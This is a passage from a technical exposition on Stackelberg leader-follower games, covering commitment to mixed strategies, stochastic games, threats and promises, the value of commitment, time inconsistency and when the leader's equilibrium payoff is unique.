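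The unique optimum must be a corner of every best-reply region that contains it. If it is mixed, it is not a corner of the set of all lotteries, so it can be a corner of a region only where that region meets another. The follower is then indifferent between at least two replies, and the leader's payoffs from them are equal only by coincidence. In the inspection game they differ by 9.5. Bulinski and colleagues also show that small differences are rare when payoffs vary widely. If the leader's payoffs are uniform between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the difference is at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W.

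Their theorem implies that a randomly drawn game has a weak equilibrium only if the optimal commitment is pure. The strong and weak values of a randomly drawn game almost surely coincide. If the optimal commitment is mixed, it gives the leader less than this common value when the follower breaks ties against her, and every other commitment gives her less even when ties go her way. No commitment then attains the weak value, so the missing endpoint is typical of games in which the leader needs to randomise.

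### Realization plans

The proof covers game trees too, because listing every complete plan for each player turns the tree into a table. The list can be very long; a leader with ten information sets and two moves at each has 1,024 pure strategies. Perfect recall allows a much shorter description.

A realization plan gives each sequence of a player's own moves a weight equal to the probability that the player's plan contains all the moves in the sequence. The empty sequence has weight 1. Under perfect recall, only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each information set, and the weights of the sequences that extend it by one move there must add up to its weight. If none of the leader's ten information sets comes after another, she needs only 21 weights, including the one for the empty sequence.

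Suppose the inspector can inspect once, on Monday or Tuesday, or not at all. The inspectee can cheat on one of the two days, and on Tuesday he doesn't know whether she inspected on Monday. The payoffs are as before. Let m be the weight of "inspect on Monday" and t the weight of "skip Monday, inspect on Tuesday". Skipping Monday has weight 1 − m, so skipping both days has weight 1 − m − t.

Cheating on Monday gives him an expected payoff of 1 − 10m, and cheating on Tuesday gives him 1 − 10t. He complies if neither is positive, and she then gets −(m + t). Her best plan is m = t = 1/10, which gives her −0.2, while any plan that leads him to cheat gives her −6 or less. As a behavioural strategy, she inspects on Monday with probability 1/10 and, if she did not, on Tuesday with probability (1/10) ÷ (9/10) = 1/9.

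If we used behavioural probabilities, the condition for Tuesday would include the probability of skipping Monday times the probability of then inspecting on Tuesday. The weights replace this product with a single variable. In any tree, the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the chance probabilities along the path, the leader's weight for her moves and the follower's weight for his. If the follower uses a fixed pure plan, his weights are all 0 or 1, so both players' expected payoffs are linear in the leader's weights. Her realization plans form a closed polytope, and the follower has finitely many pure plans. The four steps of the proof then apply with realization plans in place of lotteries over rows.

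If the leader forgets her own moves and can use only behavioural strategies, her payoff may not be linear in any such weights. It is still continuous in her move probabilities, so an optimal commitment exists by the more general argument.

### Where existence fails: stationary strategies

A discounted stochastic game has finitely many states, each with its own payoff table, and play goes on forever. In every period, the players' actions determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. A player with discount factor β values a payoff n periods away at βⁿ times its size. A stationary strategy specifies one lottery over actions for each state, regardless of what happened earlier.

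When the leader commits to a stationary strategy, the follower faces a one-player decision problem in which some stationary plan is best from every starting state. In a stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's commitment must also be best from every starting state. Bucarey and colleagues give a two-state game in which no commitment meets this condition.

| State | Leader's action | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
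|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | U | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Opening | D | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Final | U | −1, −2 | −2, 1 |
| Final | D | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

Play stays in the opening state if the actions are D and L. Otherwise it moves to the final state and stays there. The leader's discount factor is 1/8, and the follower's is any positive number below 1.

If play starts in the final state, the leader should commit to D there. The follower is then indifferent and breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing R. This gives the leader 2 in every period, worth 2 ÷ (1 − 1/8) = 16/7 in total.

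If play starts in the opening state, the same commitment causes trouble. The follower gets 1 per period for as long as she plays D and he plays L, but 0 in the final state. He therefore stays, and she gets 0 forever. She can get him to leave in two ways:

- She can commit to U in the final state, where he will answer R and get 1 per period. Leaving is now as good for him as staying, so he leaves in her favour. She gets 1 at once and −2 in every later period, worth 1 − 2/7 = 5/7.
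- She can commit to D in the final state but play U with probability 1/3 in the opening state. Staying then brings him ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0 per period, which is no better than leaving. He leaves, and she gets 0 at once and 2 in every later period, worth 2/7.

Her best commitment from the opening state is therefore to play U in the final state. If play started in the final state, U would give her −16/7 instead of the 16/7 she would get from D. No stationary commitment is best from both states, so the game has no stationary strong Stackelberg equilibrium. This is true whenever her discount factor is below 1/5. At 1/5 or above, committing to D in the final state is at least as good from the opening state too, and an equilibrium exists.

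An optimal stationary commitment exists for each starting state separately, by the general continuity argument. When Bucarey and colleagues ran an optimisation program on this example, the answer depended on how they weighted the starting states. With weights of 100 to 1 in favour of the final state, the program returned the commitment worth 16/7 there, and with the weights reversed it returned the one worth 5/7 in the opening state.

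A stationary equilibrium is guaranteed to exist if the follower cares only about the current period, or if the leader alone controls the moves between states. In both cases, the follower picks the action with the highest immediate payoff for him, so the leader's plans for other states don't affect his choice. If instead the leader cares only about the current period, existence isn't guaranteed, because the counterexample also works when her discount factor is 0.

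Solving the game one state at a time runs into the same difficulty. Value iteration, a standard method for one-player problems, repeatedly solves the current period while holding the values of future states fixed. When the leader's discount factor is 1/4, the counterexample has a stationary equilibrium worth 2/3 to her from the opening state, but value iteration converges to a solution worth 0. It treats the follower's future gains from staying as fixed, even though the leader could remove them by playing U with probability 1/3 in every period. When her discount factor is above 1/3, the method cycles and never converges.

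### Commitments with memory

The leader does better if her strategy can depend on past play. In the two-state game, she can play D in the opening state and switch to U there if the follower stays. Staying then gives him 1 now and −2 in the next period, while leaving gives him 1 now and 0 afterwards. He therefore leaves at once, and she gets 1 now and 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of 1/8, her discounted payoff is 9/7, compared with 5/7 under the best stationary commitment, and no outcome of the game would give her more. She plays D in the final state wherever play began, so the conflict between the two starting states disappears.

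In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) withdrew their earlier theorem that every discounted stochastic game has a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in stationary strategies. Their proof had assumed that some leader strategy is optimal from every state, and had used backward induction even though the leader's later behaviour affects the follower's earlier choices.

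Conitzer supplied the counterexample, in which play passes through three states in a fixed order. In the first state, only the follower's action matters. L gives him a tiny gain and gives the leader −M, where M is large, while R gives both players 0. In the second state, only the leader's action matters. U gives the follower −M and D gives him 0, while the leader gets 0 from either. Play then stays in the third state forever, and nothing happens there.

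A stationary leader cannot make her action in the second state depend on what the follower did in the first, so he plays L and she loses M. If she commits to U after L and D after R, he plays R and she loses nothing. The loss from using a stationary strategy can be arbitrarily large, because M can be. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues also note in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games* that stationary commitments are generally not optimal. Vorobeychik and Singh show that stationary commitments suffice in team games, where both players have the same payoffs and discount factor. The best joint plan then solves a one-player problem, and neither player can gain by departing from it.

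Memory can matter even when every payoff is a transfer from the follower to the leader, if the two discount the future differently. *Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with discount factors of 0.9 for the leader and 2/3 for the follower. The paper uses a variant of the Stackelberg model in which the leader proposes strategies for both players and the follower accepts or rejects them before play begins.

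In the example, play can reach a state where the leader either starts collecting 1 per period forever or takes nothing. Half the time, chance brings play there directly. Otherwise the follower decides whether to go there, and he receives 1 from the leader if he does. He will go only if she then starts collecting with probability at most 3/4. After the direct route, she doesn't need to persuade him, so she collects for certain. Her expected payoff is about 6.33, but she could get no more than about 5.32 if she had to use the same probability after both routes.

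## A threat that is never carried out

The leader with memory in the two-state game never has to carry out her plan to switch to U, because the follower leaves. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) shows how such a threat works in a tree with only two moves. The tree's payoffs contain a small number e, set here to 0.1.

```
Follower --- right ----------------------- (0.9, 0.9)
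    |
    +------- left --- Leader --- yield --- (0.1, 1)
                         |
                         +------ punish -- (0, 0.4)
```

If the follower goes left, a leader without commitment yields, because yielding gives her 0.1 and punishing gives her 0. He foresees this and goes left, which gives him 1 instead of the 0.9 he would get by going right. The subgame perfect equilibrium therefore gives her 0.1. If she commits to punishing, going left gives him only 0.4, so he goes right and she gets 0.9, her highest payoff in the tree. The threat doesn't reduce her payoff because she never has to carry it out.

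A much smaller threat would be enough, because if she punishes with probability q, going left is worth 1 − 0.6q to him, which is at most 0.9 once q reaches 1/6. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) derives the general rule. Here the follower gains 0.1 by defying her if she yields and loses 0.5 if she punishes, so the smallest sufficient probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5).

At q = 1/6 the follower is indifferent, but the leader hardly needs him to break the tie in her favour, because at any larger q going right is his only best reply and she still gets exactly 0.9. This tree therefore has a weak Stackelberg equilibrium as well as a strong one, unlike the inspection game, where every step away from the tie lowered the inspector's payoff.

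### The same threat under three solution concepts

The outcome this threat produces is already a Nash equilibrium of the original tree. If the leader plans to punish, the follower does best to go right. The leader then never gets to move, so she can't gain by changing her plan.

| Solution concept | Leader's plan after "left" | Follower's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgame perfect equilibrium | yield | left | 0.1, 1 |
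| Other Nash equilibria | punish with probability 1/6 or more | right | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | punish with probability 1/6 or more | right | 0.9, 0.9 |

Without commitment, subgame perfection rejects the threat as not credible, because the leader would not want to punish after "left". Once she has committed, she no longer has a choice to make there. Her only decision in the commitment game is what to announce, and announcing the threat is optimal, so the threat is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium of that game.

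Commitment therefore adds no new outcome to this tree. It gives the follower a reason to expect one Nash equilibrium instead of another.

### A promise that the leader has to keep

Letchford's companion tree resembles the investment game. The follower can end the game by going left, or go right and let the leader choose whether to share or take.

```
Follower --- left ------------------------ (0, 0.4)
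    |
    +------- right --- Leader --- share -- (0.2, 0.9)
                          |
                          +------ take --- (1, 0)
```

Without commitment she would take, so he goes left and she gets 0. If she commits to sharing, he goes right and she gets 0.2. She does better still by committing to take with probability q. Going right then brings him 0.9(1 − q), which is at least 0.4 as long as q is at most 5/9. Her payoff is 0.2 + 0.8q, so her best commitment is q = 5/9, worth about 0.644. (Letchford's proof uses an even lottery, which gives her 0.6. The thesis prints the follower's payoff of 0.45 in its place.)

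As in the investment game, no Nash equilibrium supports the promise. The follower goes left in every equilibrium and the leader gets 0, so commitment here produces an outcome that cannot occur in equilibrium without it.

The two trees illustrate a threat, which makes the follower's deviation worse for him, and a promise, which makes the leader's preferred path better for him. Both commit the leader to an action she would rather not take when the time comes. If punishing gave her 0.2 instead of 0, she would punish even without a commitment, and telling the follower so would be what Schelling calls a warning.

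He also observes that promises hurt the player who makes them when they succeed, and threats when they fail. In the promise tree, each percentage point by which the leader lowers the probability of taking reduces her payoff by 0.008. In the threat tree, punishing with probability 1 instead of 1/6 does not reduce her payoff if the follower goes right.

Some games require both. In one of Schelling's examples, which works like a tree in which the follower moves first, the payoffs are as follows:

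| Follower's move | Leader plays i | Leader plays ii |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2, 5 | 1, 1 |
| II | 4, 4 | 5, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader would answer I with i and II with ii, so the follower picks I and she gets 2. If she only threatens to answer I with ii, he still picks I, because it gives him 1 and II gives him 0, and she gets 1. If she only promises to answer II with i, he again picks I, because it gives him 5 and II gives him 4. If she makes both the threat and the promise, he picks II and both get 4.

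She can improve on this with a lottery. Given the threat, he will choose II for an expected payoff of only 1, so she can answer II with i a quarter of the time and with ii otherwise. This gives her an expected payoff of 4.75. With a smaller threat, she would have to promise him more, so a large threat is useful in this game even though she never carries it out. The general method for solving trees uses the same idea, and the leader threatens the follower with the lowest payoff she can hold him to.

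### Does the threat have to hurt him more?

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the leader more than the follower. Schelling rejects the common assumption, which he attributes to the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that it must hurt the follower more. Suppose that punishing in the threat tree leaves the leader with −5 instead of 0. The follower's payoffs haven't changed, so he still goes right if he believes that she is bound to punish.

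Her own loss does matter if the threat might fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she has misjudged his payoffs and he will go left whatever she threatens. If punishing him gives her −5, threatening certain punishment gives her 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.28, less than the 0.1 she gets without a threat. Threatening to punish with probability 1/6 gives her 0.57. Schelling uses this kind of risk to explain why a leader might threaten only a chance of punishment.

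### How much commitment can be worth

Letchford measures the gain from commitment with three ratios. The value of pure commitment is the leader's payoff from her best pure commitment divided by her payoff without commitment. The value of mixed commitment is her payoff from her best lottery divided by that same payoff without commitment. The mixed versus pure ratio is her payoff from the best lottery divided by her payoff from the best pure commitment. In the U/D game, the three ratios are 2, 2.5 and 1.25.

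Each ratio for a class of games is its supremum over all games in the class. Letchford proves that, even with only two players, all three ratios are infinite for trees with perfect information, in which players always know every earlier move. The payoffs without commitment are those of the subgame perfect equilibrium.

In the proof, e shrinks toward 0 in the two trees above. In the threat tree, the leader gets e without commitment and 1 − e with it. In the promise tree, sharing gives (2e, 1 − e) and going left gives (0, ½ − e). The leader's best pure commitment there is worth 2e, while her best lottery is worth 2e + (1 − 2e)/(2 − 2e), which approaches ½.

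| e | Threat tree, no commitment | Threat tree, commitment | Ratio | Promise tree, pure | Promise tree, lottery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.644 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.02 | 0.515 | 25.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 999 | 0.002 | 0.501 | 251 |

The smallest sufficient threat is to punish with probability e/(½ + e), so it shrinks as the ratio grows. When e is 0.001, the leader multiplies her payoff by 999 by threatening to punish with probability 1/501.

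*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) compares these ratios to the price of anarchy, which measures how much total welfare players lose by acting selfishly. Such ratios depend on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 1 to all the leader's payoffs changes nobody's choices, but it reduces the first ratio in the table from 9 to 1.9/1.1, or about 1.7. The ratio can grow without bound because the leader's payoff without commitment can be arbitrarily close to zero, although her gain from commitment in these trees is always less than 1.

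The ratios also depend on which equilibrium would occur without commitment. In the threat tree, the leader's favourite Nash equilibrium already gives her 0.9, so the ratio would be 1 if that equilibrium were the baseline. Letchford avoids this ambiguity with a two-by-two game, structured like the U/D game, in which dominance leaves only one equilibrium. That equilibrium gives the leader e, while a pure commitment gives her 1 − e.

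### Plans that the leader would rather revise

Once the follower has gone right in the promise tree, the leader would like to change her plan. Taking with probability 5/9 is worth 0.644 to her, but taking for certain is worth 1. Her plan is time-inconsistent, meaning it is optimal at the start but what remains of it is not optimal later.

*Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Lü, Ma and Wang, 2026) defines time inconsistency by restarting the game at points along the path that the original solution produces. By this definition the threat is time-consistent, because the follower goes right and play ends. The leader would regret her threat only if the follower went left. Subgame perfection is stricter because it also covers subgames that play never reaches.

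According to Lü and colleagues, Simaan and Cruz noticed time inconsistency in 1973 and proposed the feedback Stackelberg solution as an alternative. The leader still moves first at each stage, but she can't commit to her moves at later stages, so backward induction finds the solution. In the two trees above, only one player moves at each stage, so moving first within a stage gives the leader no advantage. The feedback solution is therefore the subgame perfect equilibrium, and the leader gets 0.1 in the threat tree and 0 in the promise tree.

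The leader keeps part of her advantage when both players can act at the same stage. *Stackelberg Stopping Games* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) gives an example in which a sponsor leads and a developer follows. Either can end their project at date 0 or 1, and otherwise they complete it at date 2.

| Sponsor stops at | Developer stops at 0 | Developer stops at 1 | Developer stops at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
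| 1 | 2, 3 | 5, 2 | 5, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the sponsor commits to continuing until date 2, the developer also continues, and both get 4. But at date 1 she would rather stop and collect 5. If she can't commit, the developer expects this and leaves at date 0, which gives him 3 and her 2. She does better to stop at date 0 herself, because when she announces that she is stopping, the developer prefers not to stop at the same time, and both get 3.

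The feedback solution therefore gives her 3, compared with 4 from a pure commitment. In the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, he stops at date 0, she plans to stop at date 1, and she gets 2. She therefore gains from announcing each day's decision first, even when she can't commit to the next day's.

A lottery helps her here too. Suppose she commits to stopping at date 1 with probability ½, and the developer sees what she does that day before acting. Staying is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3 to him, the same as leaving at date 0. If he stays, she gets 4.5. Zhang and Zhou assume that an indifferent developer leaves as early as possible, and under that rule she can get close to 4.5 but not reach it.

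### What could hold the leader to her word

Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) note in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* that a leader who commits to responses to future events needs a way to enforce her threats. Slantchev's lecture notes in *National Security Strategy* (2014) list three sources of credibility: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk.

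*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives many examples. A driver can speed up until she can no longer stop, which leaves the other driver with the last chance to avoid a crash. An insurance company can threaten to sue over an accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because its reputation affects later cases. A government that gives foreign aid can split a large threat into small ones, cutting aid slightly after each misuse of funds. The government loses little by making the first few cuts, and they show that more will follow.

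A penalty for breaking her word can also commit the leader. In the threat tree, she gets 0.1 more by yielding than by punishing, so any penalty above 0.1 is enough to make her punish. In the promise tree, she gets 0.8 more by taking than by sharing, so the penalty must exceed 0.8 to make her share. She never incurs a penalty that is large enough, because she keeps her word.

A penalty for taking cannot support the leader's lottery in the promise tree. She would randomise only if the penalty were exactly 0.8, and she would then get 0.2 whether she shared or took. To get 0.644, she could let a device that others can check decide whether she shares or takes, and face the penalty for disobeying the device instead of for taking.

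Penalties can also be renegotiated. Suppose the payoffs are in money and the leader owes a third party 0.2 if she yields. After "left", she would rather punish than pay, so the third party would get nothing and should accept even a small payment to cancel the debt. The follower would gain 0.6 from the cancellation. If he expects to buy it for less than 0.1, he goes left and the threat fails. Schelling notes more generally that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment.

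The follower has no such interest in undoing a promise. If the leader in the promise tree owes him the penalty, he loses 0.9 by releasing her from it after "right", while she gains only 0.8, so no price would suit both of them. A promise is therefore easier to enforce by contract than a threat, because the follower himself wants to enforce it.

A follower may also doubt that the leader has bound herself. Suppose he thinks she is bound with probability b. If she threatens to punish and he expects her to yield when unbound, going left is worth 1 − 0.6b to him, so the threat works if b is at least 1/6. A promise to share requires more trust. If he expects her to take when unbound, going right is worth 0.9b, which is at least 0.4 only when b is at least 4/9.

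These figures assume that she commits to punishing or sharing for certain. The minimal threat and the best promise leave the follower indifferent even if he believes her completely, so any doubt makes them fail. A leader who expects doubt can make a larger threat without lowering her payoff, as long as the threat works, but a more generous promise does lower it. If b is 0.8, for example, she must reduce the probability of taking from 5/9 to 4/9, and her payoff falls from 0.644 to about 0.556 if she keeps her word.

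In practice, b may depend on the threat. Schelling writes that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Vague terms also weaken a threat, because the follower can see that both sides will look for a loophole when it is time to carry it out. The follower can also pre-empt the threat by going left before the leader has committed, or by making himself unreachable. Schelling finds it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and concludes that who can commit, and how, is mostly an empirical question.

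## Ties the leader cannot break: when the value is unique

The inspector could deal with a follower who broke ties against her by inspecting slightly more often. This works only if some nearby commitment makes the reply she wants his only best one. In some games no such commitment exists, and her payoff can then depend on what he does when he is indifferent. Three claims about uniqueness are easy to confuse:

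- All strong Stackelberg equilibria of a game give the leader the same payoff. This is always true.
- All subgame perfect equilibria of the commitment game give her that payoff. This is true for almost all payoffs, but some games are exceptions.
- All strong Stackelberg equilibria have the same leader strategy and give the follower the same payoff. This can fail even in very small games.

### Why strong Stackelberg equilibria agree on the leader's payoff

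Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both strong Stackelberg equilibria. The follower plays a best response in each, and a strong Stackelberg equilibrium maximizes the leader's payoff L over all such pairs. Therefore L(x, y) ≥ L(x′, y′) and L(x′, y′) ≥ L(x, y), so the two payoffs are equal. Bošanský and colleagues define the Stackelberg equilibrium of a game tree as a maximum over the same kind of pairs, so the proof also applies to trees.

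Different Nash equilibria of the same game can give a player very different payoffs. Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get (3, 3) if both choose A, (1, 1) if both choose B, and (0, 0) otherwise. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each plays A with probability ¼ and expects ¾. The (1, 1) outcome is an equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand a change by one player at a time, and a player who switches to A alone gets 0. If a leader commits to A, the follower's best response is also A, so every strong Stackelberg equilibrium gives the leader 3, the highest payoff in the game.

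### A reply that is best against only one commitment

The strong definition assumes favourable ties, whereas in the commitment game any best response will do. In the inspection game the follower still had no real freedom at the crucial tie, because any plan to cheat there left the inspector without a best announcement. He does have this freedom in the following game:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 9, 9 | 0, 9 |
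| **B** | 5, 6 | 5, 7 |

The follower gets 9 from either column against T, and against B he gets 1 more from r than from l. If the leader plays B with probability p, r is better for him by p, so l is a best reply only when p = 0. She would like him to answer T with l, which gives her 9, but whenever p > 0 he strictly prefers r, and she gets 5p.

Suppose the follower plans to play l with probability c after T. Announcing T then gives the leader 9c, and her best alternative, announcing B, gives her 5. She can therefore announce T if c is at least 5/9, and otherwise she announces B. Each of these plans belongs to a subgame perfect equilibrium, so her equilibrium payoffs fill the interval from 5 to 9.

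The follower also loses when c is small. He gets 9 if she announces T, whatever he then does, but only 7 if she announces B. His plan to answer T with r makes her announce B, so he gets 2 less.

### Replies that are identical for the follower

The leader also cannot break a tie between two replies that give the follower the same payoff whatever strategy the leader commits to. In the next game, columns a and b always give the follower 1.

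| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 1 | 6, 1 | 1, 3 |

If the leader plays D with probability p, column c gives the follower 3p. Columns a and b are therefore best replies when p is at most 1/3, and c is the only best reply when p is larger. The leader's favourite outcome is (U, a), which gives her 4, but she gets 0 if the follower answers U with b.

She can protect herself by playing D with probability p, which gives her 4(1 − p) if he plays a and 6p if he plays b. At p = 1/3 the lower of these is 2. Column c is also a best reply there and would give her only 1, but she can rule it out by reducing p slightly. No value of p makes him prefer a to b. She can therefore guarantee herself almost 2, but no more.

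Any leader payoff *v* from 2 to 4 is possible in equilibrium. If the leader announces *U*, the follower can play *a* with probability *v*/4 and *b* otherwise. After any other announcement, the follower can play the best response that is worst for the leader. The leader then announces *U* and gets *v*.

### The interval theorem

Von Stengel and Zamir found formulas for the two ends of the leader's payoff interval. The lower end depends on the shape of the best-reply regions. The region X(j) of a reply j is full-dimensional if it contains a commitment that the leader can change slightly in every direction while j remains a best reply. With two rows, a full-dimensional region is an interval of positive length. A non-empty region that isn't full-dimensional is flat, like the region of l above, which contains only the point T.

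Let E(j) be the set containing j and every other reply that gives the follower the same payoff as j against every commitment. A reply j is inducible if it is the only best response to some commitment. This holds exactly when j's region is full-dimensional and E(j) contains only j. In the three-column game, a and b both have full-dimensional regions, but neither is inducible because E(a) contains both replies.

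A reply cannot have a full-dimensional region if another reply, or a lottery over replies, is never worse for the follower and sometimes better. This is why the region of l is flat. A region can also be flat without such dominance. Suppose he gets 1 for correctly guessing which of two rows she plays, and a third column gives him ½ whichever row she plays. That column gives him the same as tossing a coin between the two guesses, and it is a best reply only if she plays each row half the time.

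The theorem says that the leader's payoffs in the subgame perfect equilibria of the commitment game are exactly the numbers from V(weak) to V(strong), where

**V(weak) = max { min over k in E(j) of L(x, k) : X(j) is full-dimensional and x ∈ X(j) }**

**V(strong) = max { L(x, j) : x ∈ X(j) }**

Both maxima run over j as well as x. V(weak) is the same number as in the earlier definition, where it was a supremum. The formula can use a maximum because it leaves out the ties that the leader can break with a small change. A proof takes four steps:

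1. In every subgame perfect equilibrium the follower plays a best response to the announced x, so the leader gets at most V(strong).
2. Take a commitment in the interior of a full-dimensional region X(j), and suppose another reply k ties with j there. The difference F(x, j) − F(x, k) is linear in x, is zero at that commitment and is not negative anywhere around it, so it must be zero everywhere. Hence k is in E(j), and the leader gets at least the minimum over E(j). Since interior commitments come arbitrarily close to the best one in the region, she can guarantee almost V(weak), and no equilibrium gives her less.
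3. She cannot guarantee more. There are finitely many regions, and the flat ones are too thin to cover even a small neighbourhood, so every commitment belongs to some full-dimensional X(j). If he answers with the reply in E(j) that is worst for her, she gets at most V(weak).
4. Let x\* be an optimal commitment under the strong definition, and let v be any number from V(weak) to V(strong). At x\* his worst best response for her gives her at most V(weak), by step 3, and the one she prefers gives her V(strong), so some lottery between them gives her exactly v. Suppose he uses this lottery at x\* and otherwise picks the best response that is worst for her. No other announcement then gives her more than V(weak), so announcing x\* is optimal.

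Leonardos and Melolidakis interpret the lower end of the interval as the leader's safety level, the quantity that von Neumann and Morgenstern sought with their minorant game. They also credit the theorem with settling an old objection to leader-follower models. Earlier writers usually assumed that an indifferent follower either helps or harms the leader, although neither assumption follows from the follower's own interests.

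The leader's value is unique if the follower's reply in some strong Stackelberg equilibrium is inducible. Leonardos and Melolidakis give a sufficient condition that one can check without finding the equilibrium: every best-reply region is full-dimensional or empty, and no two replies are equivalent. The value can also be unique when this condition fails, for example in zero-sum games, where the follower's ties don't affect the leader.

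### Comparing the interval with Nash payoffs

Von Stengel and Zamir also show that the leader's payoffs with commitment are, as a set, at least as high as her Nash payoffs. Her highest Nash payoff is at most V(strong), by definition, and her lowest is at most V(weak). The second bound follows from restricting the follower to replies with full-dimensional regions and, among equivalent replies, to those that are worst for the leader. The usual fixed-point proof still shows that a Nash equilibrium exists under this restriction, and by step 3, each reply he uses in that equilibrium gives her at most V(weak).

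This comparison does not rank every pair of equilibria. In the first game above, (T, l) is a Nash equilibrium that gives the leader 9, while one equilibrium of the commitment game gives her 5. If gaining the power to commit moved her from the first to the second, she would lose 4. Conitzer therefore limits his claim that commitment never hurts to cases where ties are broken in the leader's favour or she can break them with a small adjustment.

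### A threat with nothing to spare

The same problem can arise with a threat in a game tree. In the tree below, the follower can stop the game or continue and let the leader choose.

```
Follower --- stop -------------------------- (5, 1)
    |
    +------- continue --- Leader --- punish --- (0, 1)
                             |
                             +------ yield ---- (1, 2)
```

If she commits to punishing with probability q, continuing gives him q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q. This is more than the 1 he gets by stopping unless q = 1. Her harshest threat therefore leaves him indifferent, and any weaker threat makes him continue. The lowest payoff she can hold him to after he continues, called the punishment value of that part of the tree, equals his outside option.

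Suppose he stops with probability s when she threatens certain punishment. The threat then gives her an expected payoff of 5s. Her best alternative is to commit to yielding, which gives her 1, so she can announce the threat in equilibrium whenever s is at least 1/5. Her equilibrium payoff can therefore be anything from 1 to 5. Without commitment she would get 1, since she would yield and he would continue.

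In the threat tree of the previous section, certain punishment left the follower 0.5 worse off than complying did, so the leader could make him strictly prefer to comply. A much smaller margin is enough. If punishment gives him 0.99 here instead of 1, continuing gives him 2 − 1.01q, which is less than 1 when q exceeds 100/101, or about 0.990. Stopping is then his only best reply to certain punishment, and the leader gets 5 in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

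The next table shows what happens in all three games if the follower's payoff from the reply the leader wants changes by 0.01. The change applies to (T, l) in the first game, to both entries of column a in the second, and to "stop" in the tree.

| Game | Leader's equilibrium payoffs | With 0.01 more for him | With 0.01 less for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows T and B | 5 to 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Identical replies a and b | 2 to 4 | 4 | 2 |
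| Stop or continue | 1 to 5 | 5 | 1 |

Either change makes the leader's payoff unique, but they lead to opposite ends of the interval. An analyst who isn't sure of the follower's payoffs to the second decimal place therefore cannot choose between 9 and 5 in the first game by arguing that the coincidence is unlikely. Changing the leader's payoffs by 0.01 would not help, because the best-reply regions depend only on the follower's payoffs.

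### Persuading a judge

A model can also be meant to describe a situation with an exact tie. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) give an example in which a prosecutor leads and a judge follows. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.25. The prosecutor commits to an investigation, which is a rule for sending the judge a message that depends on whether the defendant is guilty. The judge sees the rule and the message, then either acquits or imposes a life sentence or the death penalty.

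The judge gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and is indifferent between a life sentence and the death penalty. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from the death penalty, which she finds immoral.

Her best rule under favourable ties sends the message "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for one third of the innocent ones. The judge receives it with probability 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.5, and half of the defendants labelled guilty are guilty. He is then indifferent between acquittal, a life sentence and death. Her expected payoff is 0.5 if he chooses life and −0.5 if he chooses death. She could make him strictly prefer conviction by labelling slightly fewer innocent defendants guilty, but she cannot influence his choice between the two sentences. Sending no information gives her 0, because he acquits. Her equilibrium payoffs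 range from 0 to 0.5.

Persuasion can also produce the problem of column l, where a reply is best in only one extreme case. Suppose the follower can accept a free ticket that pays him 1 in one of two equally likely states and nothing in the other. The leader loses 1 if he accepts. He is willing to refuse only if he is certain the ticket is worthless. If she reveals the state, her expected payoff is −½ if he refuses worthless tickets and −1 if he accepts them. Her payoffs fill the interval between these numbers.

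Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the leader's payoff in a finite persuasion game is unique if every state has positive probability and every action is the follower's only best response to some belief about the state. A follower who is trying to guess the state meets the second condition, for example, because each guess is his only best response when he is certain that it is right. They also show that the leader's payoff is unique for almost all follower payoffs, whatever the prior probabilities and her own payoffs.

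Their proof of this genericity result considers, for any set of states, the belief at which an action's advantage over the follower's best alternative is largest. A problem arises only if this largest advantage is exactly zero, so that the action can tie for best but never be strictly best. Adding a constant to all the follower's payoffs from the action adds the same constant to the advantage, so only one value of the constant can make it zero. Randomly drawn payoffs hit that value with probability zero.

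The same reasoning, with the leader's lotteries in place of beliefs, confirms that the interval is a single point with probability one in a randomly drawn payoff table. Bulinski and colleagues use this fact but say they could not find a reference that states it explicitly. They quote von Stengel and Zamir's result for a dense set of games, which is weaker because a dense set can have probability zero.

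Uniqueness also matters if the follower has slight doubts about the commitment. Suppose that, with a small probability, the prosecutor can secretly choose the message after learning the truth. Lipnowski and colleagues study such games when the leader's payoff depends only on the follower's action. As that probability goes to zero, the leader's lowest equilibrium payoff approaches the lower end of the original interval, which is 0 for the prosecutor. If the interval is a single point, slight doubts barely lower her payoff in any equilibrium.

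### Are generic payoffs enough in a game tree?

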